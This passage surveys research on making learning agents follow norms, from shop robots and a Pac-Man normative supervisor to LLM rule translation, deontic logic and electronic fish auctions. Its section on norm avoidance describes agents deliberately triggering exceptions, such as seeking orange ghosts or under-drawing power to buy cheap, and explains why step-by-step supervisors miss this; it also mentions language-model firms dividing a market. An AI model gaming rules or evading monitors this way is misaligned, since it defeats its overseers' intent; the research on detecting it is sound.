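Robby senses the store through seven rays that detect which objects they hit and at what distance. These readings, its own speed and a few facts, such as what it is near and what it is holding, make up 162 input numbers when the store has 13 items on sale. Most of these numbers describe drills, axes and screwdrivers that are irrelevant to the purchase.

Tomic and colleagues used the grounding to shorten the list to 39 numbers. The list now gives details only of objects that the grounding links to the institution, here the battery and the cash register. A single number records that some other object is there. This also changes what Robby learns, because the input now describes "goods" and "the place for paying" rather than a battery and a cash register. The policy's outputs are abstract too, and the grounding translates "get goods" into the behaviour a particular robot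 uses to do it.

They ran five experiments, usually with ten independent training runs for each setting:

1. In a simplified store with three items, Robby learned to comply from the reward for full adherence alone.
2. With 13 items and the same reward, only one of the ten runs on the full input succeeded within about 4 million steps. Nearly all the runs on the abstract input reached near-optimal behaviour.
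3. The researchers changed the grounding so that a drill counted as the goods. Without retraining, Robby found the drill, picked it up and went to the till to pay. They then moved the policy to a different robot in a factory yard.
4. With the two norms about leaving added and the dynamic rewards switched on, learning from the full input improved steadily, but some runs had still not reached near-optimal behaviour after 4 million steps. The abstract input with dynamic rewards gave the best results. Restarting after a violation worked slightly better than only stopping the rewards.
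5. A second robot, Kobby, played the seller. It had to receive payment at the till at the same moment as Robby paid. Each robot learned its own policy, both trained in parallel, and both came close to the best possible behaviour.

The most striking result came from the factory test, in which a slower robot called Forky had to lift boxes from a conveyor belt and take them to a container's hatch. The boxes moved, and sometimes there were none. The researchers grounded "get goods" in lifting and "pay" in leaving the box at the hatch. Using the policy transferred from the store, Forky reached the hatch in most episodes, though Tomic and colleagues give no exact rate. A robot that trained from scratch in the factory yard achieved nothing significant in 4 million steps. Training the transferred policy in the yard for another 200,000 steps did not improve it, and its reward began to fall.

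The same test shows that the policy captures little of what a sale involves. If leaving a box at a hatch can count as paying, then Robby has learned only to fetch one kind of thing and take it to another kind. The norms require only this behaviour, which is useful for a robot.

All five experiments were simulated. Grasping an item or transferring money always worked in a single step, so the robots had none of the vision and grip problems of real ones. The training ran on a desktop computer with one graphics card, and the failures at 4 million steps show the limits of that set-up in 2019 rather than of learning in general. The two-robot sale was also unusual because neither robot could gain by cheating the other. Apart from a penalty for each step, they received rewards only for compliance.

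### When breaking the norm pays

A trader normally tries to make a profit while following norms, and these aims can conflict. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, studied this kind of conflict in the video game Pac-Man, where the player eats food pellets in a maze while ghosts hunt it. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghosts for extra points. Neufeld added a norm that Pac-Man must be benevolent, with "counts as" rules stating that eating a ghost counts as eating a person and that eating a person counts as not being benevolent. Pac-Man must therefore give up the extra points to comply with the norm.

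A theorem prover determines when the agent has broken a norm. It receives the norms and the facts about the current state, both written in defeasible deontic logic, in which an exception can override a general rule. If the prover derives that an action is forbidden, the agent receives a penalty for taking it. The agent learns separate estimates of future points and future penalties. In one version, it adds the two estimates together, with a weight on the penalties. In the other, it considers only the actions with the lowest expected penalty and chooses the one with the most expected points.

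Neufeld proves that the size of the penalty does not change which policies have the lowest expected penalty. Doubling it doubles the expected penalty of every policy, so their order stays the same. The theorem does not ensure that training will find one of the best policies. Neufeld calls a policy ethical if no other policy has a lower expected penalty, and in some environments such a policy still breaches norms.

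Neufeld tested the agents with and without a normative supervisor, a component that blocks forbidden actions during play. The small game had one ghost on a 5-by-3 grid. The large game had two ghosts and a bigger maze, and the agent used a simplified description of the maze instead of a full table of states. The penalty-trained agents in this table used the weighted sum.

| Game | Training | Supervisor | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per 1,000 games |
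|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Points only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Small | Points and penalties | No | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Small | Points only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Small | Points and penalties | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |
| Large | Points only | No | 90.8% | 1,546 | 1,669 |
| Large | Points and penalties | No | 91.9% | 1,228 | 34 |
| Large | Points only | Yes | 91.1% | 1,216 | 43 |
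| Large | Points and penalties | Yes | 90.4% | 1,204 | 21 |

In the small game, penalties cut the number of ghosts eaten to a sixth, but the agent still committed 142 breaches in 1,000 games. The same agent ate only one ghost when the supervisor was on, so almost all of these breaches were avoidable. Training had taught it to avoid ghosts most of the time, but a learned policy is not guaranteed to comply when its estimates are wrong.

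Strict ranking failed in another way in the large maze, where Pac-Man stayed at its starting position and so could not break any norm. The shop example has the same loophole, because every "use" norm holds if nobody does anything. Prohibitions with absolute priority, on their own, favour an agent that never acts, so a trading robot trained this way would also need obligations to pay and deliver.

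A learning agent can also fail to learn a norm because its inputs omit a distinction the norm depends on. Neufeld gave Pac-Man permission to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. In the large maze, the agent's inputs included the number of ghosts nearby but not their colours, and it kept avoiding both. After Neufeld added colour to the inputs, the agent ate blue ghosts freely, though it still ate 20 orange ones in 1,000 games. Robby could have the same problem. Its 39 inputs suit the store's norms, but a new norm about keeping clear of other shoppers would have no effect until somebody added shoppers to the inputs.

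### Checking each action as it comes

The supervisor comes from a 2021 paper by Neufeld, Ezio Bartocci, Agata Ciabattoni and Guido Governatori. At every step it translates the current state and the norms into logic, runs the theorem prover, and removes the forbidden actions. The agent then takes the remaining action it rates highest. If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the norm system it violates and allows only the least bad. The check does not rely on the agent's policy, so it works even if the policy is opaque.

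In the small game, the supervisor stopped the points-trained agent from eating any ghosts, but the agent's wins fell from 68.5 to 46.6 per cent. The agent had learned to play a game in which eating ghosts was allowed, and the supervisor interrupted it at the last moment. Neufeld compares this to a self-driving car that reaches the boundary of a private estate before finding out that it may not enter, and has to turn back. A car that had learned the rule would have taken another road from the start. Combining penalties in training with the supervisor gave the fewest breaches in the large maze, and in the small one it gave the most wins with almost no breaches.

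The supervisor guarantees that the agent takes a compliant action whenever one is available. In the large maze, sometimes none was available, probably because Pac-Man was trapped between two edible ghosts and had to eat one. The supervisor checks only the current step, so it cannot keep the agent out of such traps. The penalty-trained agent had learned to avoid some of them and ate fewer ghosts without a supervisor than the points-trained agent did with one. Shielding, a related technique that Neufeld describes, uses a formal specification and a simplified model of the environment to keep an agent from entering unsafe states. It offers more foresight than the supervisor, but someone has to supply the model.

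The guarantee also depends on the facts that reach the prover. The supervisor needs no model of the environment, but it needs correct labels for what is true in each state. In Pac-Man, the game supplies them without error. In a shop, they would come from cameras and other sensors, and if a motor is labelled as a battery, the prover will reach a wrong conclusion even though its reasoning is valid. Even with perfect labels, Pac-Man ate one ghost in the small game because it ran into the ghost in the same move in which it ate the power pellet, so the ghost became edible too late for the check.

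Some norms can't be checked one action at a time. "The buyer must pay" sets no deadline, so doing something else at any given moment isn't a breach, and a supervisor that only blocks forbidden actions has nothing to block. A rule that the buyer must pay before leaving is much easier to apply, because the supervisor can block the exit until the labels include a payment, though the labels must then carry some history. Designers who want obligations checked this way have to tie them to a later action or a time limit.

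Researchers are still working on separate reasoning components. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, a 2026 paper, presents an architecture that combines neural networks with explicit reasoning, and cites the work on normative supervisors.

### Agents that create their own exceptions

An agent can pass every check and still defeat the purpose of a norm. Alcaraz (2026) calls this norm avoidance in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*. He noticed it while testing his own design, in which advisers representing different stakeholders train a reinforcement learner and argue over whether a norm applies in a given situation. Norms in such systems have exceptions, and a learner that gains from an exception has an incentive to trigger it.

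In another version of Pac-Man, the agent may not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts still earns points, so the agent does best by seeking out orange ghosts and standing beside them. Alcaraz also describes a market in which an agent may buy electricity from the national grid only if it has drawn less than it needs from a shared pool. The agent deliberately draws slightly too little, buys from the grid while electricity is cheap, and stores it until prices rise. Each step is permitted when the agent takes it, so a supervisor that checks only the present state would allow the whole sequence.

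Alcaraz's remedy is to track who caused the exception. The agent learns to estimate how likely each action is to lead to a norm being set aside. It counts as responsible if it picks an action when another would have made this less likely. The basic method then ranks actions first by fewest violations, second by fewest departures from norms that the agent itself caused to be set aside, and third by most reward. Buying from the grid would score poorly on the second criterion.

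Responsibility alone would be too strict a test. If the agent drew less from the pool to share electricity with its neighbours, and could not have shared it otherwise, the later purchase is acceptable under Alcaraz's definition. The basic ranking also misses cases in which something other than the agent caused the exception, but the agent could still have reached its goal while complying fully. For example, a car might drive on the pavement to get past a blocked road when it could have taken a detour. Alcaraz proposes extended rankings for these cases, which require the designer to mark which states count as reaching a goal.

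He compared the methods on six small cases in which every action has only one possible result. In a market, whether an exception arises may depend on what several other traders do, so it would be much harder to estimate how much an agent contributed to causing it.

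## Can rules written for people be turned into norms a machine can check?

Any adult can follow the rule "customers must pay before leaving the shop", but the robots and game-playing programs described so far worked from norms that researchers had already written in formal notation. In a real market, somebody has to turn a rule like this into a structured norm, the norm into a measurable condition, and the condition into sensor readings, and each step can change what the rule means.

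### From a sentence to a structured norm

Social scientists already have a method for taking rules apart. Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*, an article from 1995, divided such statements into an attribute (who), a deontic (must, may or must not), an aim (does what), conditions (when, where or how) and an "or else" (the penalty). *Governance in Practice* (2026), which applies a simplified version to the rules of open source software projects, lists the object of the action alongside the aim. The shop rule fills most of the slots:

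| Component | In the shop rule | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Customers | Is a child who comes in with a parent a customer? |
| Deontic | Must | Nothing |
| Aim | Pay | How much, for what, and by what means? |
| Conditions | Before leaving the shop | Where does the shop end? |
| Or else | None | What happens to someone who doesn't pay? |

In Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, a statement with a "must" but no penalty is a norm, and adding a penalty, or "or else", makes it a rule. "Customers pay before they leave" has neither, so it is a shared strategy. Roboticists use "norm" more loosely, for statements with or without a penalty. Wasik and colleagues compared their own norms to this grammar, matching roles to attributes, actions to aims, and artifacts to conditions. The last match is loose because artifacts are objects, and a condition such as "before leaving the shop" is not.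 In Tomic and colleagues' framework, expressing that condition requires a separate "before" norm.

Filling in the slots shows that the rule, taken literally, requires even a customer who takes nothing to pay. People add "for anything they take" without noticing, but a program that follows the formal text won't add it. A fuller version would be "a customer who has taken goods must pay the listed price for them before leaving the shop".

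The rule also relies on definitions that nobody has written down. *IG Parser* (2025), which presents software for encoding texts in a revised version of the grammar, separates constitutive statements from regulative ones, as Searle does. A definition of paying would be constitutive. If a promise to pay on Friday counts as paying, a thief can comply by making one. Most people who pay by card would be in breach if only money in the shop's account counted, because the money often takes a day or more to arrive. Many shops would count a card payment once the bank approves it, and a village shop might also accept a regular customer's promise. Whoever formalises the rule has to choose a definition, and that choice sets the shop's credit policy.

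### From the norm to the camera

A program also needs a testable version of "leaving the shop". Here is one, where a is a customer, g is an item and t is a time:

∀a ∀g ∀t: if a carries g across the exit line at t, then ∃t′ < t: the till records a payment for g at t′

The formula requires any item that crosses the line to already have a payment recorded against it. This lets a friend pay, which seems right, but it also changes which actions break the rule. If the line runs across the threshold, a customer who takes an unpaid scarf to the doorway to see its colour in daylight breaks the norm. A customer who eats a sandwich in the aisle and leaves without paying complies, because no item crosses the line. Moving the line to the pavement helps with the scarf, unless the shop has shelves outside, but the sandwich needs another norm.

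Thresholds like this line can also vary within a single project. In Wasik and colleagues' corridor experiments, the guidance norms stayed active while visitors were "following" the leading robot. A lone visitor counted as following only within 3.2 metres of the robot. In the runs with two visitors, the researchers set the limit to infinity, so visitors counted as following wherever they were. This was a sensible way to keep the norms active for the whole experiment, but it meant that "following" was tested differently in the two sets of runs.

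Even a good condition depends on what the sensors record. If another customer blocks the camera's view of the till, the program has no record of a payment, even if one took place. Some automatic checks treat a missing record as if the event never happened. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) turns university policies into checks on a database. In one example, a student with no registration on file fails the check, whether the student forgot to register or a clerk forgot to enter it. A safer design for a shop would add the verdict "unknown" and send those cases to a person. Wasik and colleagues planned for missing data in a similar way by giving their robots a default formation to use when they lost track of the visitors' positions.

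Small error rates also matter more than they appear to, because most customers pay. Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop and 10 leave without paying. A system that catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 990 raises about 20 alarms, half of them against people who paid.

### Language models as translators

Formalising rules by hand is slow. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, cite anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder manages only four or five pages a day. To test whether language models could do the work, they had models from OpenAI and DeepSeek translate 22 passages on complaint handling from Australia's consumer code for telecommunications into defeasible deontic logic, the notation used in Neufeld's supervisor. They compared the output with 52 rules written by experts.

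In the final comparison, the models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly but had more trouble with the conditions attached to them. The best set-ups reproduced 36 of the 52 rules in full, or 69 per cent. One of these, a version of GPT-4o with extra training on other parts of the code, produced 45 rules, so 80 per cent of its output matched. Common faults were too many preconditions, too few, or the wrong ones. In the shop, such a fault would mean a norm that correctly requires payment but applies to the wrong people or at the wrong time.

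Cross-references caused another problem. Under the code, a supplier may close a complaint only with the consumer's consent or after complying with certain other clauses. The models created a suitable condition for compliance with each of those clauses, but did not use it when they formalised the clauses. The norm on closing complaints therefore looks complete, but nothing else in the formal text can make those conditions true.

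The 69 per cent may be too high or too low. Horner and colleagues refined their instructions using passages from the section they tested, which probably helped the models. But the scoring penalised models for valid rules that the experts had left out. For example, the code requires suppliers to explain their priorities to a customer who asks for urgent treatment, and some models encoded this duty although the experts hadn't.

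Kaewsawee and colleagues worked with a larger body of text and a much smaller model, Mistral 7B, which can run on a home graphics card. Their system extracted 443 rules from 81 pages of policies at the Asian Institute of Technology in Thailand and correctly classified 86.9 per cent of them as obligations, permissions or prohibitions. The model did worst on permissions, getting 49 of 75 right and misclassifying 22 as obligations. In a shop, the same mistake would turn "customers may return goods within 14 days" into a duty to return them.

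The system also did much worse on a different kind of text. On 200 clauses from lease contracts, its average F1 score, which combines accuracy with coverage and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.81 to 0.37. Leases often grant permission with the phrase "shall be entitled to", and the model took "shall" to mean an obligation. Stronger models might well avoid this mistake, but a shop that switches from return policies to supplier contracts would need to retest its translator.

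A more serious loss appears in one of the paper's examples. "All students must pay tuition fees before each semester" becomes a check that the student's record contains at least one fee payment. The check leaves out "before each semester", so a student who paid once, late, would pass. Another example keeps the timing of "students must register before classes begin" only in the name of a database link, "registerBefore". Somebody else has to work out whether the student registered in time before creating the link. If the shop rule were translated the same way, the program would check that customers pay but not that they pay before they leave.

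*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar loss of time limits in a small trial with a model from January 2024. The model translated four statements into code, and three of the translations were wrong but at first passed as correct. One check always came out true, and another measured a satellite's distance along the Earth's surface and ignored its altitude. Four attempts with an old model can't give a useful error rate for current ones, but they show why it isn't enough for the code to run without an error message. A shopkeeper would have to test the norm on invented cases, including the scarf and the sandwich.

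There may also be no single correct translation. Horner and colleagues describe an experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act into defeasible deontic logic. When they worked independently, none of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3 per cent matched in meaning. After they agreed on a common vocabulary, between 26 and 53 per cent matched in meaning. These figures aren't directly comparable with the models' 69 per cent, but they suggest that part of the gap comes from disagreement over what the law means. Only a court can settle such disagreements with authority, and it can do so only for provisions that someone has disputed.

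### Reasonable prices and good faith

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave a general reason why such disagreements persist. He argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the general words in rules have an "open texture", meaning that they cover some cases clearly and leave others unsettled. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly applies to a car but may or may not apply to a child's electric toy car. Better drafting reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in cases they never imagined. The promise to pay on Friday shows that even "pay" has an open texture.

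Terms like "reasonable price" and "good faith" are vague on purpose, so that someone can decide what they require once the facts are known. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) uses the legal distinction between a rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, and a standard, such as reasonable care, which requires judgement. The dispute is over how much of that judgement a machine can approximate from examples of human decisions.

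Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, is fairly optimistic. He repeated three studies of ordinary people's judgements with language models, collecting nearly 10,000 simulated decisions about negligence, consent and contracts. He ran each case in a session with no memory of the others, so that a model could not adjust its answers to look consistent. Like the human participants, the models gave more weight to social conformity than to costs and benefits when judging negligence, and considered hidden fees more enforceable than fair. They were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each matters. Arbel proposes that judges consult such models about ordinary opinion, as they would consult a dictionary, but make the decision themselves.

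Patel and colleagues compared 26 models with 500 people on 25 quantities, including a reasonable interest rate, the number of weeks for returning an online purchase, and the extra cost on a $10,000 building contract. About half the people gave a reasonable amount and the rest an ideal one. Each model answered each question 20 times. The models' answers often fell within the range of human answers but varied less, and the models sometimes treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. The models' answers also tended to favour governments and companies, and were closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. The researchers call for more work to confirm these patterns. If models do favour companies, using one to police "reasonable" cancellation fees could systematically favour sellers.

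Even if they accept all these results, critics of approximation can object that popular opinion does not settle what a standard requires. The legal scholar Benjamin Zipursky, whom Patel and colleagues quote, holds that applying a standard typically involves reasoning about its purpose. In a 1932 case about tugboats, which Arbel cites, Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that common practice never sets the standard. If every kiosk in an airport charges nine euros for a bottle of water, a passenger can still argue that this normal price is unreasonable. In surveys, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia found that the amounts people call reasonable lie between what they consider average and what they consider ideal, so a program that calculates average prices would capture only part of what people mean by "reasonable".

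The evidence for approximation is strongest for routine cases. Patel and colleagues asked for numbers without giving any facts about a particular dispute, which tests whether models share people's sense of the usual range but not whether they can weigh the circumstances of a hard case. Good faith is even harder to judge because it often depends on a trader's motives, which a log of bids and deliveries doesn't record.

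A market operator could combine the two views by automatically approving any price within, say, 10 per cent of the recent median and having a person judge the rest. This would work for batteries, which are similar and sell often, but not for a one-off antique. Sellers would also have a reason to price at the top of the range, as Alcaraz's Pac-Man sought out orange ghosts to qualify for the self-defence exception.

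### A shop inside a school

Even clear norms can conflict when two institutions apply at once, a problem Tomic and colleagues left to future work. In a school shop, the customers are both pupils and buyers, and the same act can have a different status in each institution. Selling sweets may be part of the shop assistant's job in the shop but against the rules in the corridor. A program would need a separate grounding for each institution and a record of where each norm came from.

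Some conflicts between norms are easy to resolve. Suppose the school bans phones and the shop accepts payment by phone or card. A planner given both sets of norms as constraints can select card payment for a pupil who has a card. But suppose a pupil has eaten a sandwich in the shop but not paid for it when the fire alarm rings. The shop's norm forbids her to leave before paying, and the school's norm requires her to leave at once. No course of action satisfies both, so a planner that must satisfy every norm returns no plan.

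Lawyers traditionally resolve such conflicts with three maxims:

- The higher authority prevails (*lex superior*). The school's evacuation rule beats the shop's payment rule if the shop operates under the school's authority.
- The more specific rule prevails (*lex specialis*). "Pupils may use phones to pay in the shop" beats a general ban on phones.
- The later rule prevails (*lex posterior*). This year's price list replaces last year's.

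A program can apply the maxims about authority and date if each norm is labeled with its issuer and date of adoption. Specificity is easy to compute when one norm has all the conditions of another plus an extra one. But "customers with unpaid goods" and "people in the building during an alarm" overlap without either group containing the other, so neither norm is more specific. The maxims can also conflict. If the school adopts a new general ban on phones, the ban is later but the old exception for the shop is more specific. Lawyers often keep the older exception unless the rule-maker meant to abolish it, and determining that again requires interpretation.

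Defeasible deontic logic avoids some of this by letting the designer rank individual rules. In the notation that Horner and colleagues use, where [F] means forbidden and [O] means obligatory, the fire alarm case could look like this:

r₁: unpaidGoods(X) ⇒ [F] leave(X)

r₂: fireAlarm(X) ⇒ [O] leave(X)

r₂ > r₁

To prove that the pupil must leave, the program first needs a rule with that conclusion whose conditions hold, such as r₂. It must then show that every rule with the opposite conclusion either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger rule. r₁ applies, but the last line ranks r₂ above it, so the pupil must leave. Without that line, the program could prove neither conclusion.

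The ranking overrides only the ban on leaving. The pupil still owes the price of the sandwich if the designer wrote the duty to pay as a separate norm. But if the designer wrote "pay before leaving" as a single norm and switches it off during an alarm, the debt disappears too.

Instead of ranking norms, a system can score each action by how much it violates them, as Neufeld's supervisor does when no compliant action is left. This gives an answer even to conflicts that nobody foresaw, but the answer depends on how the system counts violations. If every norm counts equally, two minor shop rules could outweigh one evacuation rule.

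Automatic translation supplies only some of the rankings between rules. Kaewsawee and colleagues' system recorded 12 cases among its 443 rules in which one rule overrides another, all from one university's policies. These cases capture exceptions, such as a registrar's power to waive a course requirement in cases of hardship, and the system stored them for a later reasoning program to use. A school's rulebook is unlikely to specify how it ranks against the shop's refund policy, so somebody with authority over both, such as the head teacher, has to decide. An online market with buyers and sellers in several countries may have nobody with that authority.

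## What happens when a trader breaks an obligation?

The pupil who ran out of the school shop when the fire alarm rang was right to leave, but she still owes the price of her sandwich. If she never pays, the shop needs another rule, perhaps that she owes extra or can no longer buy there. Such a rule is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which van der Torre and Tan define as one in force only if someone has violated another obligation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives the example of a library whose readers ought to return books by the due date and must pay a fine if they don't.

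Trading robots need these rules because a planner that accepts only adherent trajectories can't guide them after a breach. Once a buyer has taken the goods before paying, nothing the buyer does later can make the whole trajectory adherent, so the planner finds no plan, even though paying late is better than not paying.

### Chisholm's puzzle in a shop

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that contrary-to-duty obligations are hard to express in logic. His puzzle transfers easily to a sale on credit. A buyer has taken a battery home, and these four statements are true:

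1. The buyer ought to pay.
2. It ought to be that if he pays, he does not return the battery.
3. If he does not pay, he ought to return the battery.
4. He does not pay.

A shopkeeper could say all this without contradicting herself. Standard deontic logic, the textbook logic of obligation, writes "it ought to be that" as O, "not" as ¬ and "if … then" as →. With p for "the buyer pays" and r for "the buyer returns the battery", the statements become:

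1. O p
2. O(p → ¬r)
3. ¬p → O r
4. ¬p

In this logic, if it ought to be that p, and it ought to be that p leads to ¬r, then it ought to be that ¬r. Lines 1 and 2 therefore give O ¬r, so the buyer ought not to return the battery. Lines 3 and 4 give O r by ordinary inference, so he ought to return it. Axiom D of this logic rules out opposite obligations: ¬(O A ∧ O ¬A), where ∧ means "and". The four statements therefore lead to a contradiction, even though each is sensible.

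The obvious repairs cause other problems. Dropping axiom D would allow duties to conflict, but in this family of logics a single conflict makes everything obligatory, even burning down the shop. Rewriting line 2 as p → O ¬r removes the contradiction, but the new line follows from line 4 alone, because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. It would therefore hold whatever duty it assigned to a buyer who pays. Rewriting line 3 as O(¬p → r) has a similar defect, since it follows from line 1 whatever r stands for.

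Even without the contradiction, O p and O r combine into O(p ∧ r), a duty both to pay and to return the battery. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. A program that acted on this duty would take both the buyer's money and the battery.

### Conditional duties and chains of repair

Dyadic deontic logic avoids the contradiction by giving conditional duties their own symbol. O(r/¬p) means that, given that the buyer does not pay, he ought to return the battery. One way to interpret it is to rank the possible outcomes from best to worst:

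1. He pays and keeps the battery.
2. He does not pay and returns it.
3. He pays and returns it.
4. He does not pay and keeps it.

A conditional duty holds if the best outcomes that meet the condition also fulfil the duty. The trader pays in the best outcome overall. He keeps the battery in the best outcome where he pays, and returns it in the best outcome where he doesn't. All three duties therefore hold, and they are consistent with the fact that he does not pay. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) shows the same consistency for Chisholm's original example, in which Jones ought to go to the aid of his neighbours and, if he goes, ought to tell them he is coming.

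A drawback of this solution is that O(r/¬p) and the fact ¬p do not automatically give a plain duty to return the battery. Someone has to specify when the conditional duty takes effect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Decew argued that the condition must be settled as well as true. A buyer who can still pay should therefore pay rather than return the battery.

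José Carmo and Andrew Jones built this idea into a logic with two kinds of duty. The buyer's ideal duty is to pay and keep the battery. Once it is settled that he won't pay, his actual duty is to return it. But in their system the buyer's own decision can settle that he won't pay, and according to an objection in the encyclopedia, this makes it too easy to escape a duty. A purchasing program could delete payment from its plan and so replace its duty to pay with a duty to return the goods. Carmo and Jones published a revised version of the logic in 2022, and *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (2026) continues the discussion. A market can avoid most of this difficulty by setting a deadline. If payment is due by Friday at noon, non-payment is settled only then, regardless of what the buyer intended earlier.

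Defeasible logics instead let some conclusions give way to others. In a version by the philosopher Daniel Bonevac, the duty that follows from the facts takes precedence, so the program concludes only that the buyer ought to return the battery. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires derived obligations to be consistent with the facts. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) uses a programming language called answer set programming to represent norms as constraints that can be pre-empted.

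These methods prevent the clash, but they can blur the difference between an overridden duty and a violated one. During the fire alarm, the school's rule overrode the ban on leaving, so the pupil broke no rule by going. When a buyer ignores his bill, no rule overrides his duty to pay, so he violates it. If the program deletes that duty as soon as non-payment becomes a fact, it no longer has a reason to call him a defaulter.

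A reparation chain keeps both duties on record. In defeasible deontic logic, a designer can write one with the symbol ⊗:

takesGoods(X) ⇒ [O] pay(X) ⊗ return(X) ⊗ payDamages(X)

The program reads the chain from left to right. A buyer who takes the goods has a duty to pay. The program concludes that he has a duty to return the goods only if it establishes that the duty to pay applied and that he did not fulfil it. It reaches the duty to pay damages only if he has also failed to return the goods. The program keeps the duty to pay on record as violated, so an auditor can distinguish a buyer who paid from one who returned the goods.

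The chain ranks the outcomes in order of preference, unlike a rule that the buyer must either pay or return the goods, which treats both as equally good. A trader that cares only about costs can still choose whichever outcome is cheapest. If returning a used battery costs nothing, buyers could borrow batteries without paying. The logic can determine which duty comes next, but a market also needs a way to get traders to fulfil it.

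### The fish auction: blocking the wrong move

Regimentation makes a breach impossible, so no remedy is needed. The best-known examples come from a group of researchers near Barcelona who modelled electronic institutions on Spanish fish auctions. *Agent Mediated Auctions* (Noriega, 1997) studies the fish market in the port of Blanes, where an auctioneer sells the catch by calling out falling prices until somebody bids. The market enforces rules on who may take part, presenting and delivering the fish, behaviour on the site, and keeping public commitments.

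Noriega proposed computer versions of such markets in which programs from different makers could trade. He made two changes to the rules of the hall. Every interaction passes through a computer as a message, and only these transactions count as commitments, so a nod or a spoken promise has no effect on a sale. Programs he called governors make sure the traders follow the rules.

Cuni, Esteva and colleagues, in *MASFIT*, a paper from 2004, connected software buyers to real fish auctions. The price falls by four steps a second, and the traditional procedure continues for the people in the hall. A software buyer reaches the auction in stages:

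1. A person registers with each auction house where the program is to buy, and authorizes the program to act for them.
2. A staff program admits the buyer's program to the federation of auction houses, and another admits it to a particular house.
3. The buyer's program receives details of the lots and sends an order, such as a maximum of 12 euros for a certain lot, to a staff program called a remote control.
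4. The remote control submits the bid when the falling price reaches that level.

In a run that Cuni and colleagues describe, three programs sent orders of 12, 12.5 and 10 euros for the same lot in Tarragona. As the price fell, the order for 12.5 euros would come into effect first, unless someone in the hall had already bid. None of the three programs could send a bid directly to the auction. A system called AMELI loads the institution's specification, enforces its rules, and passes messages between the participants. The specification determines which "scenes", or stages of the market, a program may enter and in what order. For example, a buyer cannot enter the auction without going through admission.

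One advantage of regimentation is that, within the channel, there are no breaches to detect, no disputes over whether a breach occurred, and no penalties to collect. As with Neufeld's supervisor, the operator also doesn't need to know how a trader's program works. Designers can check the specification for faults before trading starts.

But the filter, like the supervisor, cannot make a buyer pay, although it can reject a late bid. The market can get around this by holding the buyer's money and deducting the price itself, which leaves the buyer with no duty to break. The same method works for digital goods that the market stores and hands over, such as a file or a ticket.

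Checking messages against the protocol cannot ensure that a seller delivers a crate of sardines from a warehouse, because the seller may send a valid "delivered" message when the crate never left. The Blanes fish market prevents most of this trouble because staff tag the boxes before the sale, and buyers can inspect the catch and collect their purchases in the same hall. An online market that sells from a description lacks this protection. Noriega recognized that trading on standard descriptions moves the problem to the point where the market admits the goods, and that such trading would need guarantees on quality, delivery and refunds. Holding the payment until the buyer confirms delivery protects buyers, but it also lets a dishonest buyer take the sardines and deny receiving them.

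Traders can also avoid the channel. Noriega describes sellers in Blanes who take their catch elsewhere by truck or negotiate privately with an absent buyer. Even if a buyer and a staff member conspire, all their messages may be valid. Noriega leaves that risk to supervision, insurance and the law.

Blocking actions also makes the market less flexible. Electronic bidding in Blanes replaced some of the staff's discretion with fixed rules, which Noriega thinks probably made the auction fairer and more reliable. But he saw no point in automating everything. The auctioneer chooses how long to pause between lots, which harms nobody. Updating buyers' credit case by case also benefits the market. A program that blocked every purchase above a fixed credit limit would turn away a reliable buyer who needed twice her usual order one morning.

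### When the market lets the breach happen

Enforcement can address breaches that a filter cannot block. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods in a simulated market where language-model agents run competing firms. The simulation rejects infeasible quantities, so no firm can produce more than 100 units a round. The rules also forbid firms to divide the market by each specializing in a different product, but the simulation does not prevent them from doing so.

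The ban on dividing the market would be hard to enforce with a message filter, because the breach is a pattern across firms and rounds, and each firm's output in any one round may be legal. Blocking the pattern would mean forbidding ordinary production decisions that might form part of it. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore leave output decisions to the firms, monitor the results, and penalize offenders with published sanctions that escalate from a warning to a fine to suspension from the market.

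These steps put the "or else" of Crawford and Ostrom's grammar into a form that a program can carry out. For example, if a firm in good standing breaks the rule that firms must choose quantities independently, it receives a warning, written "Active → Warning". Traders are able to break the rules, but the enforcement program can make only the changes of status that the published rules list, and it records each one in a log that nobody can rewrite. These limits guard against invented penalties, but not against a mistaken finding that a trader broke a rule.

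The harshest sanction, suspension, is itself a form of regimentation, because the simulation sets the firm's production to zero whether or not the firm cooperates. Fines work the same way, because the market deducts them from the firm's payoff. If a fine only created a further duty to pay, a trader could ignore that duty too. A reparation chain therefore has to end in something the operator can do without the trader's help, such as keeping a deposit or closing an account.

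Fines and repairs also serve different purposes. A buyer who never received his sardines wants the fish or his money back, and a fine paid to the market gives him neither. The ladder in *Institutional AI* is meant to deter violations and bring firms back into compliance, and its fines do not compensate customers who paid too much. A real market would usually need both fines and repairs.

### What a monitor can establish

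Enforcement depends on a monitor, the program or person that compares traders' behaviour with the norms. The evidence it needs differs from one norm to another:
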